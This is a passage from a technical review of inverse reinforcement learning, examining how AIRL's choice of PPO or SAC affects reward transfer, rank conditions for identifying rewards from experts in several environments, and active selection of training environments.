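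These differences are too small to rank the three methods, especially since the experts and training algorithms differed. The new agents were trained on the f-IRL reward with SAC, while the true-reward score of 315.5 came from TRPO. SAC might have scored higher on the true reward too, in which case f-IRL's share would be less than the 45 per cent these numbers suggest. A later table gives f-IRL 232.5, but this is its best run with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other methods' figures are unchanged.

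### PPO and SAC inside AIRL

Several of the failed attempts used SAC or another off-policy algorithm, which reuses data from earlier policies. On-policy algorithms such as PPO and TRPO learn only from data collected with the current policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the choice between the two types largely explains AIRL's mixed results.

They trained AIRL with PPO or SAC in the original environment and then used PPO or SAC to train a new agent on the recovered reward. They compared all four combinations on five transfers:

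- from a maze with an opening on the right to one with an opening on the left
- from the same right-hand maze to a more complicated one
- from a maze with two barriers to that same complicated maze
- from the healthy ant to the ant with disabled legs
- from the healthy ant to an ant with legs twice as long

Each combination ran five times, and the results appear as learning curves. In all five transfers, SAC agents trained on rewards learned with PPO scored close to SAC agents trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Using PPO in both stages was clearly competitive only on the simplest maze.

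The combination of PPO and SAC also did better than OPIRL, an off-policy relative of AIRL that Hoshino, Ota and colleagues introduced in 2022 partly to improve generalisation to new environments. This comparison comes from researchers proposing a competing method, so it is weaker evidence about OPIRL than an independent test would be.

As in the retraining tests, a low score does not necessarily mean the recovered reward is bad. The same recovered reward could look poor with PPO and nearly perfect with SAC, so a control agent trained on the true reward has to use the same algorithm as the agent being tested.

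Zhang, Liu and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on when they froze the reward. In the maze, they treated the reward as learned after 4 million steps, then tested five random checkpoints from the next million steps and the final checkpoint. They did the same on the ant after 9 million steps. The rewards from all of these checkpoints transferred well. The two rewards tested in the complicated maze also led to similar performance, although AIRL had learned them in different mazes.

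However, AIRL imitated the expert better with SAC than with PPO. On Swimmer, Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, it learned faster with SAC and came close to the expert's score. Earlier attempts to combine AIRL with SAC had imitated badly, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute their success partly to making several policy updates for each discriminator update. Their transfer results contradict their claim that a good policy guarantees a good reward, because the reward learned with SAC transferred worse than the one learned with PPO.

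It is also not entirely clear which reward they transfer. The algorithm they print uses the full logit, log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), not g alone. If π is the old learner's policy, this reward is zero everywhere after perfect imitation and can't guide a new agent. If π is the new agent's policy, the reward amounts to f plus entropy. That could transfer well, because the shaping terms in f depend on the states the agent reaches. The good results fit the second reading better, but under that reading they test f, not g, the state-only reward that the theory is about.

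### Why SAC might spoil the reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. They derive that AIRL with SAC recovers

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')]

where f is a function of the state alone, α is SAC's weight on entropy and π is the expert's policy. The last term depends on how random the expert is in the next state. Since the dynamics determine which state comes next, they conclude that SAC entangles the reward with the training environment.

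The derivation assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If the expert is also soft-optimal with the same α, both Q-functions contain the same entropy term, so these terms cancel and the last term in the formula disappears. It also disappears if the expert is deterministic, since log 1 = 0. The formula therefore describes a mismatch between the expert and the learner, not a general flaw in training with entropy.

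A simpler reason SAC can cause problems is that it adds an entropy bonus to AIRL's reward, f − log π(a|s), which already contains one. When the learner matches the expert, AIRL's reward is zero for every action, so only SAC's bonus remains, and it pushes the policy towards random behaviour.

Suppose an expert makes a single choice between two actions and picks action 1 with probability 0.9. The best discriminator's logit for each action is log(π_E/π), where π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. With this logit as the reward and an entropy weight of 1, SAC settles where π is proportional to π_E/π, so π² is proportional to π_E. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so the learner picks action 1 only 75 per cent of the time.

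In a task with many states, this more random learner also visits states at different frequencies than the expert does. This difference remains in f, as it does early in AIRL's training, and can distort g.

This explanation fits the f-IRL results. Both f-IRL and the neural maximum-entropy method used SAC to train their learners, yet their rewards transferred to the disabled ant about as well as AIRL's original reward did. Neither method subtracts log π in its learned reward, so SAC counts entropy only once. Their expert was also trained with SAC. However, AIRL's reward can sometimes transfer even with an entropy term, as in the maze, where Fu and colleagues used an entropy regulariser with a weight of 1.0.

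In their later paper, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou run the same five transfers but now attribute the poor rewards to the variance of off-policy training. The ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) corrects for the difference between the current policy π and the older policy π_b that collected the data. If π chooses two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and π_b chose them equally often, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1 but have a variance of 0.64. For an on-policy algorithm the ratio is always 1, so the variance is zero. They argue that the extra variance of off-policy training destabilises the careful matching AIRL needs to recover a reward.

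Standard SAC doesn't use this ratio, so the variance calculation doesn't apply to it. SAC learns Q from stored transitions and uses the current policy to choose the action in the next state. Old data could still harm AIRL in some other way, but f-IRL learned a transferable reward with SAC, so off-policy training can produce one.

An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help separate the two explanations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried TD3, one such algorithm, inside AIRL. Its returns varied widely over ten runs in the original maze. They attribute this to TD3's deterministic policy, which gives the discriminator too little overlap with the expert's behaviour. Since TD3 didn't reliably imitate the expert even there, the experiment can't show whether removing the entropy bonus improves transfer.

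### Failed conditions as a rival explanation

According to Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, several other papers that found poor transfer attribute it to the requirement that AIRL's training environment link all its states, or to gaps in the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou offer their rank condition in response, but as the section on theory showed, it doesn't guarantee that the reward can be identified.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof, and they show that the choice of algorithm matters on these tasks. PPO and SAC learned from the same original environments, so a condition on those environments can't by itself explain why the reward from one transferred and the reward from the other didn't.

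But successful transfer doesn't show that the conditions hold. In the maze, any reward that rises steadily towards the goal, even one that differs a lot from the true reward, will lead an agent round the wall on either side. On the ant, the true reward doesn't depend only on the state, yet an agent can earn a good score by moving forward. A wrong reward can pass both tests if its errors don't affect the new route or gait.

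A more direct test would be to measure the EPIC distance from the true reward to the rewards learned with PPO and SAC. If the PPO rewards were much closer over a broad range of transitions, the training algorithm would be the likely cause of the difference. If both were far from the true reward, PPO's success would be due more to the particular mazes and ants than to accurate recovery.

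## Learning from experts in several environments

Demonstrations from one expert in one environment leave the reward ambiguous unless the learner assumes something about the reward's form, such as that it depends only on the state. Demonstrations from a second environment can replace that assumption if the expert optimizes the same reward there under different dynamics.

In the robot example, the "stay" and "move" actions swap effects. Before the swap, a soft-optimal expert in the hall chooses "move" 71 per cent of the time. After the swap, "stay" leads to the dock, so an expert trained on the same reward chooses "stay" 71 per cent of the time. The reward log π(a|s), copied from the first expert, predicts "stay" only 29 per cent of the time. The learner can discard this reward because it fits the first expert's demonstrations perfectly but the second expert's badly.

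More generally, one soft-optimal expert cannot reveal a reward change of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]. The expected value depends on where actions lead, so each environment hides a different set of changes. A change escapes notice in both only if some potential Φ produces it under the first dynamics and some potential Ψ produces the same change under the second. For the robot, this requires

- Hall, stay: Φ(hall) − 0.9Φ(hall) = Ψ(hall) − 0.9Ψ(dock)
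- Hall, move: Φ(hall) − 0.9Φ(dock) = Ψ(hall) − 0.9Ψ(hall)
- Dock, stay: Φ(dock) − 0.9Φ(dock) = Ψ(dock) − 0.9Ψ(hall)

and a similar equation for moving from the dock. Let x be the amount by which Φ is higher at the dock than in the hall, and y the same difference for Ψ. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = −y, and subtracting the second from the third gives x = y. Both differences are therefore zero, and the only hidden change is a constant. The two experts determine all four rewards up to that constant, even if moving has an energy cost that no state-only reward could represent.

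### A test for two environments

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if equations like these have only constant solutions. Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a rank test. Their test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a, made up of I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. Two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The robot's two wirings give the required rank of 3.

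Random environments easily meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A ten-by-ten grid also met the condition when its two versions differed only in how often moves didn't go as intended.

The two experts can even share an environment if they discount the future at different rates. The test then reduces to the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert.

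No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. A delivery robot cannot affect the weather, so an extra reward for sunny days would not change its behaviour in any environment. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the robot's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer, which holds when observing an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward.

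One test used a windy grid with 400 states. Four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, never provided enough information to determine the reward, but the recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour under new winds. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, yet the recovered reward transferred to a third, much more volatile economy.

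### Environments that are too alike

The rank test assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of two environments that pass the test but are nearly useless in practice.

Their example has two states, which we can again call the hall and the dock, with a reward of 1 at the dock. In the first environment, the agent's next state is the hall with probability 0.75, whatever action it takes. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the hall raises it to 0.25 + β. The two environments together pass the rank test for any β above zero.

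A recovered reward with the wrong sign, −1 at the dock, explains the first expert perfectly because actions in the first environment have no effect. In the second environment with β = 0.01, the expert chooses the special action 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward, and the wrong reward predicts 50.2 per cent. A learner would need roughly 50,000 choices in the hall to tell these apart with reasonable confidence.

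The mistake is costly in a third environment where the agent can either remain in the hall or go to the dock for good. The wrong reward keeps it in the hall. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of 4.81, out of a best possible value of about 16.2 including entropy. (Their printed formula describes a slightly different third environment, but the reported loss matches this one.)

They propose measuring how different two environments are with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. If a reward is written as a vector with one entry for each state-action pair, the reward changes that can't be detected from an expert's behavior in an environment form a subspace. Principal angles compare the subspaces of two environments one direction at a time, starting with the directions that are closest together.

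The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the expert's policy in any environment. If the second angle is also zero, some other change to the reward also leaves the expert's policy in each environment unchanged, and the environments fail the rank test. If the second angle is tiny but not zero, they pass, but small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The second angle is about 84 degrees for the robot's two wirings and about 0.4 degrees for the example with β = 0.01.

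Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use these angles to prove that a reward that makes both experts nearly optimal transfers to any dynamics if the second angle between the two training environments is large enough. They also prove that a reward learned from only one expert transfers to a new environment if the largest angle between the old and new environments is small enough. Similar training environments therefore help little in identifying a reward, even though similarity makes the reward easier to reuse.

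### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed choosing them adaptively in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the method looks for environments in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst and asks for demonstrations there. It produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random did. However, it came with no guarantee and has to solve many reinforcement learning problems before each choice.

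Villin and colleagues instead estimate how much information about the reward each environment would provide, by measuring how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward. For a single choice between two actions, this information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. It is 0.25 when the expert is indifferent and 0.09 when it picks one action 90 per cent of the time. If a change in the reward would not affect the expert's behaviour in an environment, the information about that change is zero.

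The algorithm then chooses the environment that would add the most to the information already collected. If the reward had a single unknown parameter, each environment's score would be log(1 + new information / information so far). With many unknown parameters, a matrix version of this formula favours environments that give information about parts of the reward that earlier environments revealed little about.

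Early estimates may be too poor to guide these choices, so the proposed method first cycles through all the environments. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. If an unseen environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, it can add a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove.

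### Results on random problems

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had ten training dynamics and received 100 expert trajectories, one at a time. The experts were exactly soft-optimal for a known reward. The researchers then computed policies for the recovered reward under 1,000 unseen dynamics and recorded the largest loss in true value.

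The table shows these losses, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. Rewards were meant to transfer about equally poorly between all pairs of dynamics in the uniformly diverse sets, while some pairs in the arbitrarily diverse sets were much more alike than others. RIME is an imitation method that trains one policy to cope with several dynamics.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
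|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the benefit came from having several environments, and choosing among them added little. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, active selection cut the loss by about a third compared with cycling through the environments. It mostly selected environments whose dynamics either resembled many of the others or were very unlike the rest.

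Training on multiple environments was not enough on its own there. Cycling through all ten environments did barely better than behaviour cloning, which had seen only one and learned no reward. GAIL, which was scored by training new policies on its learned reward, did far worse than either.

The warm-up needed for the proof made the results slightly worse. In some cases, the learner could choose all its environments before seeing any demonstrations. The best version of this approach scored 12.64 on the arbitrarily diverse sets, almost the same as active selection.

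The angles between pairs of environments did not predict which sets would be harder. The search that built the uniformly diverse sets had a target of 45 degrees for the second angle, but the average it reached was only about 2 degrees, compared with 33 in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Yet the losses were much lower in the uniformly diverse sets. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which give sufficient conditions for one or two experts, but it suggests that pairwise angles are a poor guide to how much can be learned from ten environments together.

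### What an unsolvable maze reveals

A second experiment used 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. Every maze in a set had the same start and the same three goals, whose rewards the learner had to infer. Active selection without a warm-up did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling did with 100. Choosing the whole sequence in advance had worked well on the random problems but did worse than cycling on the mazes.

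The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open but unsolvable maze, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and reveals less about the squares it passes or avoids. Random wandering is informative only because the expert is soft-optimal, since a strictly optimal expert could do anything when all reachable squares are equally good.

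All these experiments used small problems that a computer can solve exactly. The theory requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. In the experiments, each state and action had its own weight, which allowed any reward but gave the learner no way to generalise from one state to another. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tested this. Recomputing a policy for every environment would also take far more computation on a simulated robot than in a maze.

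### Neural rewards in several environments

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, do learn neural rewards from several environments. They disabled different legs or joints of simulated robots and trained experts to move in different directions. The learner then faced a disability and a direction that the experts had covered separately but not together. This problem differs from the earlier ones in this section because the goal changes as well as the dynamics.

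ConTraIRL uses one network to group expert states by their dynamics and another to group them by their goal. A state's reward is its similarity to typical expert states with the same dynamics, plus its similarity to those with the same goal. The environment supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the movement, such as standing or running.

Gui and colleagues report that their method reached 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's true return on four robots. A version of AIRL adapted from the environment-design paper reached 82 to 86 per cent. It used the same fixed set of environments as the other methods, so this comparison does not test adaptive selection of environments.

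ConTraIRL also received 20 per cent of the states from an expert trajectory in the target environment. On Half-Cheetah, cutting this to 10 per cent lowered its score from 0.95 to 0.53, and removing the states lowered it to 0.04. The method therefore needs a partial demonstration of the target behaviour. In the printed algorithm, the target policy trains alongside the reward, so the results appear to measure imitation rather than test a frozen reward.

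Gui and colleagues knew the experts' true rewards but used them only to score behaviour, and did not compare them with the recovered rewards.

### Using target data without a target expert

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares a recovered reward with a known one, but uses tables instead of neural networks. There is an expert in only one environment, and the data from the target environment record only which states followed which actions.

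The usual approach estimates the reward first, then treats the estimate as correct when computing a policy for the target, so any remaining error is optimized as if it were real reward. Hao and colleagues solve both steps together, which cancels the direct effect of small errors in the estimate. They use an anchor action, as economists do, to resolve the ambiguity in the reward.

They tested this on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 expert episodes, solving the steps together reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but policy loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Even in this tabular problem, a good policy was weak evidence of a good reward. A variant that started from the two-step solution also had a policy loss of 0.168, although its reward error was more than three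 times that of the two-step method.

The simulator rewards the patient's next condition, whereas Hao and colleagues' reference reward depends on the current state and treatment and stays the same when the dynamics change. This is again the problem of folding the next state into the action. It probably matters little here, because the two environments' transition probabilities differ by only about 1.5 per cent on average, but a larger change could make the reference reward misleading.

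### Keeping the expert's goal the same

All the identification results for several environments require the experts to share a reward function. In a benchmark, researchers can arrange this by training a new expert on that function in each environment. But neural-network experts may be suboptimal in different ways, and a learning algorithm could wrongly treat those differences as information about the reward.

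Villin and colleagues allow for one kind of imperfect expert, which acts optimally for a slightly wrong reward. This adds an error proportional to the expert's own loss, and more demonstrations do not reduce this error. They also assume that the same slightly wrong reward explains the expert in every environment, which may not be true of experts from separate training runs.

When the experts are people, the learner has to assume that their goals stay the same across environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as circumstances change, such as an investor in a shifting market. This also requires the person to have adapted to the new circumstances. Suppose the robot's expert keeps its old policy after the rewiring and still chooses "move" in the hall 71 per cent of the time. The reward log π(a|s) then explains both sets of demonstrations perfectly, and the two environments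 rule out all other rewards except those that differ from it by a constant. The learner would conclude that the reward favours pressing "move" in the hall, and more data would only strengthen that conclusion.
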